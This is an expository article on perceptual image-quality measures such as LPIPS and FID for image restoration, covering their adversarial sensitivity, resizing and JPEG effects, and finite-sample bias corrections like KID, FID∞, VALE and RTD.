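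They also applied edits made against AlexNet LPIPS to other measures. Edits that moved pixels very slightly flipped 4% of choices for ST-LPIPS with AlexNet, 6% for ordinary LPIPS with VGG and 21% for E-LPIPS. Averaging over random changes, as E-LPIPS does, therefore doesn't protect against such edits in general. E-LPIPS also flipped more often than ordinary LPIPS in the shift test. Its rate on 256-pixel patches was close to 5.8% for shifts of both one and three pixels. Because the rate hardly depended on the shift, the cause may be E-LPIPS's own randomness.

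Newer measures such as DreamSim, which was fitted to human judgements, have the same weakness. *LipSim* (2023) reports that tiny edits can halve DreamSim's agreement with people, and slightly larger ones can reduce it to zero.

### The alternatives on newer data

Seidler and colleagues' comparison includes both ST-LPIPS and DISTS. It gives agreement in percent for BAPPS and rank correlation with people for the other two collections:

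| Measure | BAPPS | PieAPP | PIPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 62.9 | – | 0.407 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 0.302 | 0.504 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 68.7 | 0.542 | 0.593 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 66.7 | 0.462 | 0.594 |
| ST-LPIPS | 68.3 | 0.650 | 0.631 |
| DISTS | 68.3 | 0.693 | 0.579 |

The paper prints identical PSNR results for PieAPP and PIPAL, probably by mistake, so the PieAPP figure is omitted here. ST-LPIPS scores 0.4 points lower than AlexNet LPIPS on BAPPS but clearly higher on the newer PieAPP and PIPAL collections. DISTS scores highest on PieAPP but slightly lower than LPIPS on PIPAL, which includes the outputs of restoration methods. However, Saini and colleagues found that DISTS outperformed LPIPS-VGG on both parts of PIPAL that they tested.

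### Which errors matter for restoration

Restored images usually line up with their originals as a whole, but small local shifts can still occur in generated detail. Ghildyal and Liu (2022) cite work by Gu and colleagues, who blamed slight misalignment for the poor performance of LPIPS on some generative restoration methods.

Deliberate edits are also unlikely in an honest benchmark, but training a model to lower LPIPS can accidentally exploit the same weaknesses. Seidler and colleagues adjusted an image's pixels to minimise its LPIPS distance from an original. The score became very good, but artifacts clouded the image. A low LPIPS is therefore weaker evidence for a method if it was trained on LPIPS. The harm may be modest in ordinary training, since Kettunen and colleagues got only slightly better results on average when they trained restoration networks with E-LPIPS instead.

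The uneven treatment of different distortions matters more, because LPIPS may wrongly rank two methods if one leaves a colour cast and the other leaves blur. Using one LPIPS threshold for acceptable quality across several tasks is also risky. Image size matters too. When Saini and colleagues resized a set of rated images from 256 to 512 pixels on the short side, LPIPS-VGG's rank correlation with the ratings fell from 0.757 to 0.661.

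But restoration researchers would probably gain less by switching to JLD than the gMAD result suggests. JLD has a large advantage over LPIPS on KADID-10k, but a very small one on PIPAL's validation images, which are the kind that restoration methods produce. There, its rank correlation with human judgments is 0.624, compared with 0.620 for LPIPS with AlexNet and 0.612 with VGG.

### The case for LPIPS

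LPIPS still improves on the simplest measures, PSNR and SSIM. In Saini and colleagues' own results, LPIPS-VGG has a higher rank correlation with people's judgments than SSIM on all five collections and than PSNR on four. The difference is largest on PIPAL, where LPIPS-VGG scores 0.612, SSIM 0.363 and PSNR 0.255. Several of the more elaborate hand-designed measures beat LPIPS-VGG on the four older collections, but nearly all of them fall behind it on PIPAL's validation images. VSI, which gives more weight to the parts of an image likely to attract attention, averages 0.915 on the older collections against 0.802 for LPIPS-VGG, but scores only 0.450 on PIPAL. The exception is MAD, which treats faint and obvious distortions differently. It beats LPIPS-VGG on all four older collections and scores 0.665 on PIPAL.

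LPIPS takes about 11 milliseconds to compare a pair of 512 by 384 pixel images on an A100 graphics processor, while DreamSim takes 51. Unlike E-LPIPS, it uses no random sampling, so anyone with the same images, network, version and settings should get essentially the same score.

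## How FID is computed and what changes it

LPIPS needs an original for every result, so it cannot score models that generate entirely new images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID for such models. Its experiments used GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which one network generates images from random numbers while another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Restoration researchers later adopted FID, although their test images usually do have originals.

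### From two sets of images to one number

The computation has four steps:

1. Resize every image to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs.
2. Pass each image through the network and record 2,048 features near its end. At that point the network has 2,048 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, and it averages each channel over the grid.
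3. Calculate the mean and the covariance matrix of the features, separately for each set.
4. Put the two means and the two covariance matrices into the Fréchet formula.

The formula is

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where m₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance matrix of the reference set, and m₂ and C₂ are those of the results. The mean term, ‖m₁ − m₂‖², takes the gap between the two means for each feature, squares it and adds up the squares. It measures how far apart the centres of the two sets are.

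The rest of the formula is the spread term. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the exponent ½ means the matrix square root, which gives C₁C₂ when multiplied by itself. If the two covariance matrices are equal, the square root equals their common value and the spread term is zero.

The averaging in step 2 discards most of the information about where in a picture a pattern appeared, which LPIPS keeps. FID is a squared distance, so an FID of 20 does not mean twice the distance of an FID of 10. If every gap between the means doubles, the mean term quadruples.

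### Toy cases with one and two features

With a single feature, the covariance matrix is just the variance, and the formula shrinks to

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where s is the standard deviation, or spread. Comparing a normal distribution of mean 0 and spread 1 with one of mean 0.5 and spread 1.5 gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Half of this comes from the shifted centre and half from the wider spread. A spread of 0.5 in place of 1.5 would give the same total, so too little variety costs as much as too much.

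With two features, FID also depends on how they vary together. Suppose both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both sets, so comparing each feature separately would give an FID of 0. In the reference set the two features have a covariance of 0, but in the results they almost always rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.96. C₁ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so C₁C₂ is C₂. Its square root has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 and 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The trace of C₁ + C₂ is 4 and the trace of the square root is 1.6, so the FID is 4 − 2 × 1.6 = 0.8.

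### A coin that matches a bell curve

The FID formula uses only means and covariances, so very different distributions can have an FID of zero. For example, a fair coin that gives +1 for heads and −1 for tails has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as the standard normal distribution. The FID between them is therefore 0, even though the coin produces only two values and a sample from the normal distribution almost never equals either of them.

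*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the FID formula to a 1957 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet on the distance between two probability distributions. One way to define that distance is to pair the values of one distribution with the values of the other so that the average squared gap is as small as possible. The FID formula gives this minimum exactly for two normal distributions, but for other shapes it generally gives only a lower bound (Wu, 2026). For example, a fair coin scored as +1 or −1 has the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution, so the formula gives a distance of 0. The best pairing matches every positive value of the normal distribution with +1 and every negative value with −1, which leaves an average squared gap of about 0.40.

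Heusel and colleagues chose the normal distribution for convenience. They used only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons", and the normal distribution assumes the least beyond those two. Real Inception features don't follow it. In *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021) tested each feature for normality over 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and every feature failed. The departure is large, although a test on that many photographs would detect even a trivial one. The network turns negative values into zeros before averaging them, so no feature can fall below zero, and the researchers' histograms show values piled up near zero. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) had already noted the poor fit, and *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the measure's main drawbacks.

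Luzi and colleagues conclude that nobody can use FID as a proper distance when the features aren't normally distributed. That seems too strong, because the formula still measures a real difference between the two sets' means and covariances. Because FID is a lower bound, a large value is good evidence that two sets of features differ, given enough images, but a small value is weaker evidence that they match. The researchers' own measure, WaM, fits a mixture of several normal distributions to each set, so it can capture differences in shape. It takes about two minutes longer to compute than FID.

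### The damage tests of 2017

To check that FID behaves sensibly, Heusel and colleagues damaged real photographs by known amounts. Their reference set was all of CelebA, a large collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. They drew 50,000 of the same photographs at random and disturbed them in six ways, at three levels each:

| Disturbance | What they did | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Mixed each image with random noise | 25%, 50%, 75% noise |
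| Blur | Averaged neighbouring pixels under a bell curve | Standard deviation of 1, 2, 4 |
| Black rectangles | Put five in random places on each image | 25%, 50%, 75% of the image size |
| Swirl | Twisted the middle of the image into a spiral | Strength of 1, 2, 4 |
| Salt and pepper | Turned random pixels black or white | 10%, 20%, 30% of pixels |
| Contamination | Replaced faces with ImageNet photographs | 25%, 50%, 75% of images |

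FID rose with each increase in distortion, for all six types. On the same images, the Inception Score, the usual measure at the time, fluctuated, stayed flat or even moved in the wrong direction, which was a good reason to switch to FID.

The experiment is weaker evidence that FID can rank two good restoration methods. The distortion levels are so far apart that anyone could put the images in order at a glance. The paper describes FID as consistent with human judgement, but the researchers took the order of severity from the distortion settings and report no ratings by people. They also did not test whether different distortions that raise FID by the same amount, such as a blur and a swirl, look equally bad.

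Of the disturbances tested, black rectangles are the closest to inpainting because they look like unfilled holes, and FID clearly responds to them. But the test did not include the hard cases for inpainting, which are filled holes that look plausible at first but contain a subtle mistake.

The contamination test differs from the others because every image in the contaminated set is an undamaged photograph. FID rises only because some of the photographs show dogs or teapots instead of faces. So even in the experiments that introduced it, FID measured how well a set matched the reference set, and poor image quality was only one of the things that could worsen the match.

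### Resizing

FID also changes with details that people hardly see. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2022) studied the resizing in step 1 using FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs that FID code has to shrink from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 299 by 299.

When a program shrinks an image greatly, each new pixel should blend several old ones. Some widely used programs blend only a small, fixed number of neighbouring pixels however much the image shrinks, so they skip some pixels entirely. Hair and spectacle frames then break up into jagged specks, an effect called aliasing.

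The researchers shrank the same photographs with different software and computed the FID between the copies. A harmless choice of software would give a score near zero. With the bicubic filter of PIL, an image library for the Python language, as the standard, they found:

| Resizing method | FID from the PIL bicubic copy |
|---|---|
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 |
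| Keeping single pixels with no blending | 7.43 |

The clean-fid library resizes images correctly, and its documentation compares more filters. FFHQ images shrunk with the faulty bicubic filters in OpenCV, PyTorch or TensorFlow have an FID of 6 or more against copies shrunk correctly with PIL's bicubic filter. For all of PIL's other filters, which also work correctly, the FID is 0.75 or less.

These FIDs are large for photographs that should be identical. StyleGAN2, a strong face generator of the time, had an FID of 2.98 against FFHQ with correct resizing. When Parmar and colleagues shrank the real faces with PIL and the generated ones with PyTorch, the FID rose to 7.45. This mismatch can easily happen by accident, because many groups download precomputed statistics for the real images and process only their own results.

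Using the same faulty resizing program on both sets of images doesn't solve the problem. StyleGAN2's score then fell to 2.75, better than with correct resizing, and on a smaller set called MetFaces it fell from 65.32 to 57.46. Both scores probably fell because careless shrinking destroys some of the detail in which the two sets of images differ. No fixed correction can convert old scores into new ones, because the effect of correct resizing varies by model. In clean-fid's tables, some models' scores hardly change, and the score of one that turns horses into zebras improves from 45.51 to 43.71. In two comparisons that Parmar and colleagues ran, the choice of resizing program changed which model scored best.

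Many restoration benchmarks avoid most of this problem. Han and Wang's test images, for example, are 256 pixels wide, so FID code enlarges them, and the fault affects only shrinking. But those small images were made from larger photographs, and shrinking the photographs can introduce the same fault. When Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on FFHQ images shrunk to 256 pixels in four ways, the average FID ranged from 4.82 to 6.21. The models trained on the correctly shrunk images scored worst, perhaps because these images contain more real detail to imitate.

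### Compression

JPEG compression has an even larger effect. Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel FFHQ photographs as JPEG files and compared them with the uncompressed versions. FID was 0.23 at the highest quality setting (100), 6.08 at 90, and 20.96 at 75, which is PIL's default. PSNR at 75 was still 38.9 dB, and the researchers describe the pictures as perceptually indistinguishable. By contrast, rounding pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255 changed FID by less than 0.01.

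If a group saves its own results as lossless PNGs and a rival's as ordinary JPEGs, two equally good methods could differ by many FID points. The effect is stronger for small images, such as the 256-pixel images common in restoration tests.

Compression can also improve FID. In a test by Parmar and colleagues, StyleGAN2 was trained on photographs of churches stored as JPEGs of quality 75. Its generated images had an FID of 4.00 when saved without loss and 3.48 when compressed at quality 87. Compression removed information from the images but made them share more of the reference set's artifacts. In restoration, a reference set of JPEG files could likewise favour a method that leaves some artifacts in place over one that removes them all. The researchers recommend storing training images as PNG files and using one resizing method throughout.

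### Splitting an FID score into directions

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the FID score into parts that belong to different directions in feature space, where a direction is a weighted combination of the 2,048 features. They did this to find out whether a gap comes from artifacts, file formats or subject matter, which a single FID score does not show.

Suppose two sets have the same covariance matrix, and their means differ by 3 in one feature and by 4 in another. The first feature contributes 9 to the FID and the second contributes 16, for a total of 25. The FID can also be split along other directions. The direction from one mean to the other, which weights the features by 0.6 and 0.8, contributes all 25, and the perpendicular direction contributes 0. The contributions add up to the FID for any complete set of perpendicular directions. Lee and Kim choose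 the set that makes the largest contributions as large as possible, and then work out what those directions represent.

The main example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 text-to-image model. It generated one image for each of 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and those photographs served as the reference set. The FID was 14.6. A single direction accounts for 24.0% of it, or about 3.5 points, and the next two account for 3.8% and 2.5%. If all directions contributed equally, each would account for about 0.05%.

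To name the directions, the researchers used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. They wrote descriptions of 24 concepts, such as brightness or the number of objects. For each concept, they found the COCO photographs that fitted it best and worst, then calculated the difference between the two groups' average features. The concept closest to the main direction was simplicity of composition, which runs from cluttered scenes to a single clear subject. On average, Stable Diffusion's images lie further towards the simple end than the photographs, and this difference in means accounts for 85% of the direction's contribution to FID.

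Simple composition only approximately describes the main direction. Lee and Kim measured that concept by itself, and it accounts for 10.9% of the FID, less than half the main direction's share. Still, it was again the closest match for the main direction when they repeated the analysis with features from a different network.

The second-ranked direction involves brightness, weather and whether a scene is indoors. The generated images and the photographs have the same mean along this direction, but the generated images have only 0.56 times the variance. Their average lighting is right but its range is too narrow, which adds to FID through the spread term.

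### When more computation makes FID worse

Giving a diffusion model more noise-removal steps takes longer but reduces numerical errors in each image. Lee and Kim generated the COCO set eight times, with 15 to 50 steps. The average ImageReward, a per-image quality score from a network trained to predict human preferences, rose with the number of steps. But the FID also rose, which means it got worse.

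The main direction accounts for about two thirds of the net increase. With more steps, the images drifted further towards simple compositions and away from COCO's cluttered scenes. The 440 or so largest directions together rose by 1.62 times the net increase, but the remaining 1,600 fell slightly and cancelled the excess. The simplicity concept alone accounts for about two fifths of the net increase.

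No people rated these images, so the claim that quality improved rests on the ImageReward score. If that network gives higher scores to images with a single clear subject, its score could have risen for the same reason as the FID. Even then, the FID increase would mostly reflect a change in what the images contain, not a loss of sharpness or realism.

Whether a change improves or worsens FID can depend on the reference set. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) tested the same model with the same range of steps against six reference sets. More steps worsened FID for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which contain varied scenes or objects, but improved it for FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, which contain only faces. Lee and Kim later found that the average generated image drifts in a similar direction in all six cases, which happens to be towards the reference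 set for the face datasets.

Lee and Pak connect this to how tightly a collection clusters in feature space, which statistically explains 70.7% of the differences in trend between the collections. They also compared FID with precision, which is high when generated images resemble real ones, and recall, which is high when they cover the full variety of the real ones. FID followed precision more closely on FFHQ (precision explains 98.9% of its variation, recall 67.2%) and recall more closely on COCO (83.3%, against 67.6% for precision). Six collections and one model are a small basis for a general rule, and each collection came with its own captions, so the generated images differed as well as the references. The two studies also share a first author. Still, the reversal is clear in the scores, and one such case is enough to show that a change in FID has no fixed meaning for image quality.

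### What a lower FID means for restoration

A lower FID means that the mean and covariance of the results' Inception features are closer to those of the reference set. Better images can lower FID, but so can a closer match in subject matter, variety, resizing or compression, and readers cannot identify the cause from the score alone. Lee and Pak therefore suggest using tightly clustered reference sets such as FFHQ, or reporting how spread out the reference set is.

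The composition problem is less severe in restoration. A deblurred street scene keeps the layout of its blurred input, so the method has little freedom to simplify it. Researchers can also use the undegraded originals of the test images as the reference set, which removes most differences in subject matter, and they can process both sets with the same code.

Large holes give an inpainting method more freedom in what it adds. A method that tends to fill them with plain sky or wall would shift its results as a whole towards simpler compositions, and its FID could get worse even if every filling looked convincing. Lee and Kim's code is public, so researchers who find a gap in FID between two inpainting methods could use it to check whether the gap comes mainly from a shift like this.

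## FID computed on a thousand images

Lee and Kim generated 30,000 images to compute the FID score that they split into directions. Restoration papers usually compute FID on 1,000 images, and some use only 100. Samples this small give a poor estimate of the covariance matrix, which tends to make FID higher than it would be with unlimited images. The size of this error differs between methods, so FID can also rank them in the wrong order.

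### Why restoration papers use 1,000 images

The practice goes back at least to diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues published in 2022. DPS uses a pretrained diffusion model and, at each denoising step, adjusts the image to be more consistent with the damaged input. It needs no new training for each kind of damage, and it is a common baseline for later methods. Yismaw, Kamilov and Asif (2024) introduced a faster related method, CoDPS, in *Gaussian is All You Need*. They followed the DPS paper in testing on the first 1,000 photographs of FFHQ, and also tested on 1,000 from ImageNet.

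Computing time is a good reason to stop at a thousand images. Yismaw and colleagues measured 146.8 seconds per image for DPS on a 12-gigabyte graphics card, which comes to about 41 hours for 1,000 images and 17 days for 10,000. Newer methods and cards are faster. Luo and Huang (2026), in *Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling*, report 4.2 seconds per face for their method, PPS. But they test four tasks at three noise levels, so running PPS on 10,000 faces for every combination would take nearly six days, not counting the rival methods.

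In their November 2026 paper, Luo and Huang used 100 images per dataset for the main comparison, which covers only PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. For FID, they restored 1,000 images per dataset with PPS and up to four other methods. They chose the larger sample because N images give a covariance matrix of rank at most N − 1, so the calculation is unstable when N is small.

Other 2026 papers still report FID on 100 images. *Getting Your Guidance Weights Right in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Posterior Sampling* (Moroy, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 images from FFHQ and 100 from ImageNet to test SIMCA, a way of choosing how strongly a diffusion model should follow the damaged input at each step. *FDIR* reports FID on the 100 validation photographs of DIV2K, a high-resolution image dataset, following earlier work on compressed images.

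### Rank: how many directions a sample can fill

The rank of a covariance matrix is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Two images differ from their average along a single line, so the rank is 1. Three images lie in a plane, so the rank is at most 2. For N images the rank is at most N − 1, because the differences from the mean add up to zero and the last one therefore follows from the others.

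A set of 100 images can therefore show variation in at most 99 of the 2,048 directions, and a set of 1,000 in at most 999. The estimated variance is zero in every other direction, even if the method's results would vary there in a larger sample. Luo and Huang's objection to 100 images also applies to 1,000, because more than half of the directions still have no estimated variance.

In the notes to their FID code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Two time-scale update rule for training GANs*, Heusel and colleagues warn users to have more images than features, which means more than 2,048. With fewer, the matrix square root can produce complex numbers or fail. They recommend at least 10,000 images, ten times the usual number in restoration.

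Better numerical code can avoid the failures, because the FID formula has a definite answer even for matrices of low rank. But the false zeros still affect that answer, and an extreme example shows how much they can matter. Suppose the results and the real images have the same distribution, with 2,048 independent features that each have a variance of 1, so the true FID is 0. Now compare the known covariance matrix of the real images with an estimate from 1,000 results that has the correct total variance of 2,048.

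The estimate has to fit that total into at most 999 directions. The trace of the matrix square root is largest, and FID therefore smallest, when the directions share the variance equally. Each then has a variance of 2,048 / 999, or about 2.05, and a square root of about 1.43. Adding up 999 of these gives about 1,430. The spread term of FID is then

2,048 + 2,048 − 2 × 1,430 ≈ 1,235

So a perfect method would score at least about 1,235. In the same example, the score is more than 100 with 10,000 images and about 21 with 50,000.

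Real Inception features are far from this extreme. Many of them rise and fall together, so a fairly small number of directions contain most of the variation, and 1,000 images can estimate those directions reasonably well. The error is therefore much smaller in practice. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) reports an FID of 4.33 for StyleGAN, a face generator, on 50,000 images, which would be almost impossible if the sample size alone added 21 points.

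### Why the error does not average out

Finite-sample bias is the difference between the average score across samples of N images and the score that unlimited images would give. FID has this bias because it squares estimated quantities. For example, suppose one feature has the same true mean in both sets of images. One sample of results might overestimate that mean by 0.1 and another might underestimate it by the same amount. The errors cancel if we average the two estimates, but each one adds 0.01 to its sample's FID. Averaging FID over many repeated tests would not remove the bias, because every test has it.

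Chong and Forsyth derive its size for any smoothly curved function G of an average I. Let ξ be the error in the estimated average. Then

G(I + ξ) ≈ G(I) + ξ · G′(I) + ½ξ² · G″(I)

where G′ is the slope of the function and G″ its curvature. Over many samples, ξ averages zero, so the middle term disappears. But ξ² averages C/N, where C measures how much the individual images vary. The average score is therefore

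average FID on N images = true FID + K/N + smaller terms

with K equal to ½C · G″(I). FID depends on many averages at once, but the same reasoning applies. Doubling the number of images roughly halves the bias once N is large enough for the smaller terms not to matter.

K depends on the method under test as well as on the reference set, because methods differ in how much their results vary and in which directions. Using the same N for every method therefore doesn't make a comparison fair. Suppose method A has a true FID of 20 and a K of 10,000, and method B has a true FID of 22 and a K of 6,000. Ignoring the smaller terms, they would score as follows:

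| Images | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| 2,000 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 10,000 | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 50,000 | 20.2 | 22.1 |

Method A is better, but a test on fewer than 2,000 images would favour B.

Chong and Forsyth found this pattern in real generators. They plotted FID against 1/N for several GANs, and each model's scores lay close to a straight line, as the K/N formula predicts. The slopes, which correspond to K, differed greatly between models. Those models generated different kinds of images, so the researchers also trained two copies of DCGAN, a small GAN, with the same design. Which copy had the lower FID depended on the sample size.

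The random variation between repeated tests was small by comparison. Over 50 runs with 50,000 images each, DCGAN's FID averaged 14.61 with a standard deviation of 0.06, but a score this repeatable can still be biased.

A gap of 30 points at 50,000 images is unlikely to come from differences in K, so Chong and Forsyth go too far when they conclude that no comparison of FID at a fixed N is reliable. But FID can still rank two distributions wrongly at 50,000 images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, cite an example from *Demystifying MMD GANs*, with 2,048 normally distributed features, in which it consistently does so.

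### The same restoration methods on 100 and 1,000 images

Restoration papers seldom report FID for the same method at several sample sizes, but two of them happen to allow a rough comparison. Moroy and colleagues list scores on 100 faces for DPS and for DDRM, another diffusion method, which they took from an earlier benchmark. Yismaw and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 faces. Both tests use 256-pixel FFHQ photographs and similar damage:

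| Method and task | PSNR, 100 images | PSNR, 1,000 images | FID, 100 images | FID, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS, Gaussian deblurring | 25.87 | 26.12 | 79.75 | 26.26 |
| DPS, motion deblurring | 24.52 | 23.96 | 65.23 | 29.82 |
| DPS, super-resolution | 25.86 | 25.08 | 81.07 | 29.52 |
| DDRM, Gaussian deblurring | 24.93 | 25.90 | 92.43 | 57.88 |
| DDRM, super-resolution | 26.58 | 26.47 | 79.25 | 56.41 |

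In every row, PSNR differs by less than 1 dB between 100 and 1,000 images, but FID is between 1.4 and 3 times as high on 100 images as on 1,000. For super-resolution, DDRM has a slightly better FID than DPS on 100 images and a much worse one on 1,000.

Sample size is a likely cause of the difference in FID, but this comparison can't prove it. The groups used different photographs and perhaps different settings and reference sets, and they shrank the images differently for super-resolution. The tasks match most closely for Gaussian deblurring, where both groups used a 61 by 61 pixel kernel with a standard deviation of three pixels. Even so, the table shows that readers should not compare FID scores from papers that used different numbers of images.

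Luo and Huang scored five methods on both 100 and 1,000 images with the full-reference measures, but computed FID only on 1,000. On average, PSNR changed by 0.26 dB and LPIPS by 0.007 between the two sample sizes, and the best method stayed the same in 69 of 72 comparisons. They conclude that the results from 100 images are statistically stable. This is good evidence of stability for PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which are averages of scores for individual images and have no bias of the K/N type, but it isn't evidence about FID.

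Some of their FID scores are also odd. When the noise in the motion-blurred faces rises from 0.15 to 0.3, PPS gets worse on PSNR (from 27.08 to 25.19 dB) and LPIPS (from 0.253 to 0.283), but its FID improves from 35.32 to 31.32. Both tests use the same 1,000 faces, so sampling error may explain only part of this. The results at the higher noise level could really have features closer to those of the reference set, even though the faces are further from their originals.

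Moroy and colleagues set SIMCA's weights using from 1 to 100 calibration images, and its FID for random-pixel inpainting stayed between 19.03 and 19.20. This shows that SIMCA needs very few calibration images. But they computed every score on the same 100 test photographs, so the narrow range doesn't show how much FID would change with another 100. This is a bigger concern with ImageNet, because 100 photographs can cover at most a tenth of its 1,000 categories.

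### KID and FID∞

Researchers have tried both to replace FID and to correct it. *Demystifying MMD GANs* proposed a replacement called KID, the Kernel Inception Distance. KID uses Inception features too, but it compares images two at a time instead of estimating a covariance matrix. The similarity of two images with features x and y is

k(x, y) = (x · y / 2,048 + 1)³

where x · y multiplies the matching features and adds up the products. KID then combines three averages:

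KID = average similarity within the results + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The averages within a set leave out each image's similarity to itself. This makes KID correct on average at any sample size, including 1,000.

A simpler similarity shows how the correction works. Suppose each image has one feature, and the similarity of two images is the product of their features. If the two results have values 1 and 3, their similarity is 3, and if the two reference images have values 2 and 4, their similarity is 8. The similarity between a result and a reference image averages 6, so the distance is 3 + 8 − 2 × 6 = −1. The squared gap between the two means is 1, but with only two images per set and values this spread out, a gap of that size could easily occur by chance. KID subtracts the amount expected from chance, so it can be negative when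 two sets are very similar.

KID has high variance, so an individual score can still be far from the true value. Chong and Forsyth suggest that this is why few researchers have adopted it. KID belongs to a family of distances called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Jayasumana and colleagues also found that FID gives inconsistent results at different sample sizes, and they proposed an MMD distance that uses features from CLIP instead of Inception.

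Chong and Forsyth kept FID and tried to remove its bias. Their estimate, FID∞, uses the straight-line relationship between FID and 1/N:

1. Generate a pool of 50,000 images.
2. Draw random samples of 15 different sizes from the pool and compute the FID of each.
3. Fit a straight line to the scores, with 1/N on the horizontal axis.
4. Read off the line's value where 1/N is zero, which corresponds to unlimited images.

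They checked the line by using 50,000 images to predict the FID of 100,000, and the predictions were close to the measured scores. Chen and colleagues give an even simpler version, which splits the images into one third and two thirds:

FID∞ = 2 × FID(two thirds) − FID(one third)

Suppose the true FID is 20, K is 10,000, and 30,000 images are split into parts of 20,000 and 10,000. The larger part has an FID of 20 + 10,000 / 20,000 = 20.5, and the smaller part has an FID of 20 + 10,000 / 10,000 = 21. The formula gives 2 × 20.5 − 21 = 20 without requiring the value of K. It removes only the K/N term, so some smaller terms remain.

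### VALE and RTD

Chen and colleagues introduced two more accurate estimators in October 2026. They wrote the bias as a series,

a₁/N + a₂/N² + a₃/N³ + …

where a₁ is the K of the earlier formula. Their first estimator, VALE (Variance-Aware Linear Extrapolation), cancels several of these terms at once. It computes FID on several groups of images of different sizes and takes a weighted sum of the scores. The weights add up to 1, so the true FID stays in the sum, and they are chosen to make the unwanted terms cancel. Cancelling two terms takes at least three groups. Small groups have noisier scores, and VALE takes this into account when it sets the weights.

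RTD (Relative Taylor Debiasing) estimates the error terms directly. It uses a pilot sample to get a rough covariance matrix, then expresses the error in FID as a series around that matrix. It estimates each term from separate batches of images and stops when the remaining terms are negligible. The bias comes from multiplying a random error by itself, which using separate batches prevents.

The researchers also proved how the worst-case bias depends on the number of features, d, and images, n. They assumed normally distributed features, independent samples and a reference set whose mean and covariance are known exactly. Ignoring constant factors, the bias is d²/n for ordinary FID, d³/n² for FID∞ and d⁴/n³ for VALE with two terms cancelled. RTD reduces the bias until only random error of about √(d/n) remains, and no estimator can do better in general.

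For a practical test, they estimated the FID of seven trained ImageNet generators from 10,000 to 50,000 images, in steps of 10,000. Nobody knows the true FID, so the researchers compared the estimates with scores from 300,000 images. Even with that many images, ordinary FID was sometimes noticeably higher than the corrected scores, so they also computed comparison values with FID∞ and RTD. With Inception features, RTD had the lowest average error at 50,000 images. VALE with two terms cancelled was about as accurate with 10,000 images as FID∞ was with 50,000.

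These results strongly support using VALE or RTD to evaluate image generators. Using corrected scores as the standard could favour corrected estimators, but either VALE or RTD had the lowest average error at 50,000 images with every feature type and every standard tested, including ordinary FID.

### Extrapolating from 1,000 images

None of these tests shows that restoration researchers can correct an FID computed on 1,000 images. The smallest sample in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments has 10,000 images, and Chong and Forsyth extrapolated from a pool of 50,000.

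In the formulas, each further correction multiplies the worst-case bias by d/n, the number of features divided by the number of images. With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, this factor is about 0.04, so each correction helps a great deal. With 1,000 images it is about 2, so each correction could increase the worst-case bias. Real features vary mainly in a smaller number of directions, so extrapolation may work at somewhat smaller samples than the formulas suggest, but this would have to be tested on restored images.

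The straight line fails badly in the extreme example from earlier. K is about 1.05 million there, so the K/N term gives a score of about 1,050 for 1,000 images. The real score is at least 1,235, so the smaller terms are no longer negligible. Splitting the 1,000 images into one third and two thirds and applying the simple FID∞ formula still gives more than 1,000, although the true FID is 0.

A more basic problem with RTD is that its pilot sample alone should contain about as many images as there are features. A set of 1,000 images is less than half the 2,048 features, and RTD needs further images for the remaining steps. Extrapolation also magnifies random error, because it doubles one noisy score and subtracts another. A group that can restore only 1,000 images would do better to report KID as well as FID, and to treat small differences in either as inconclusive.

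### Own originals or separate photographs

The bias formulas assume that the restored images are independent of the reference set. This is often false in restoration, because researchers can use the originals of those same images as the reference set. Perfect restorations then score exactly 0 with any number of images. Against a separate set of real photographs, they would almost certainly score above 0, because two samples of photographs have different means and covariances.

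An example with a single feature shows how the choice of reference set affects FID. Suppose four originals have the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a method restores them as 3, 5, 7 and 9. The means are 5 and 6 and the spreads are equal, so the FID against the originals is (6 − 5)² = 1. Now suppose a separate reference set has the same spread but a mean of 4, because the four test images happened to have unusually high values. The FID becomes (6 − 4)² = 4, and a perfect method would score 1 instead of 0. Using the originals as the reference set cancels the effect of which images happened to be in the test.

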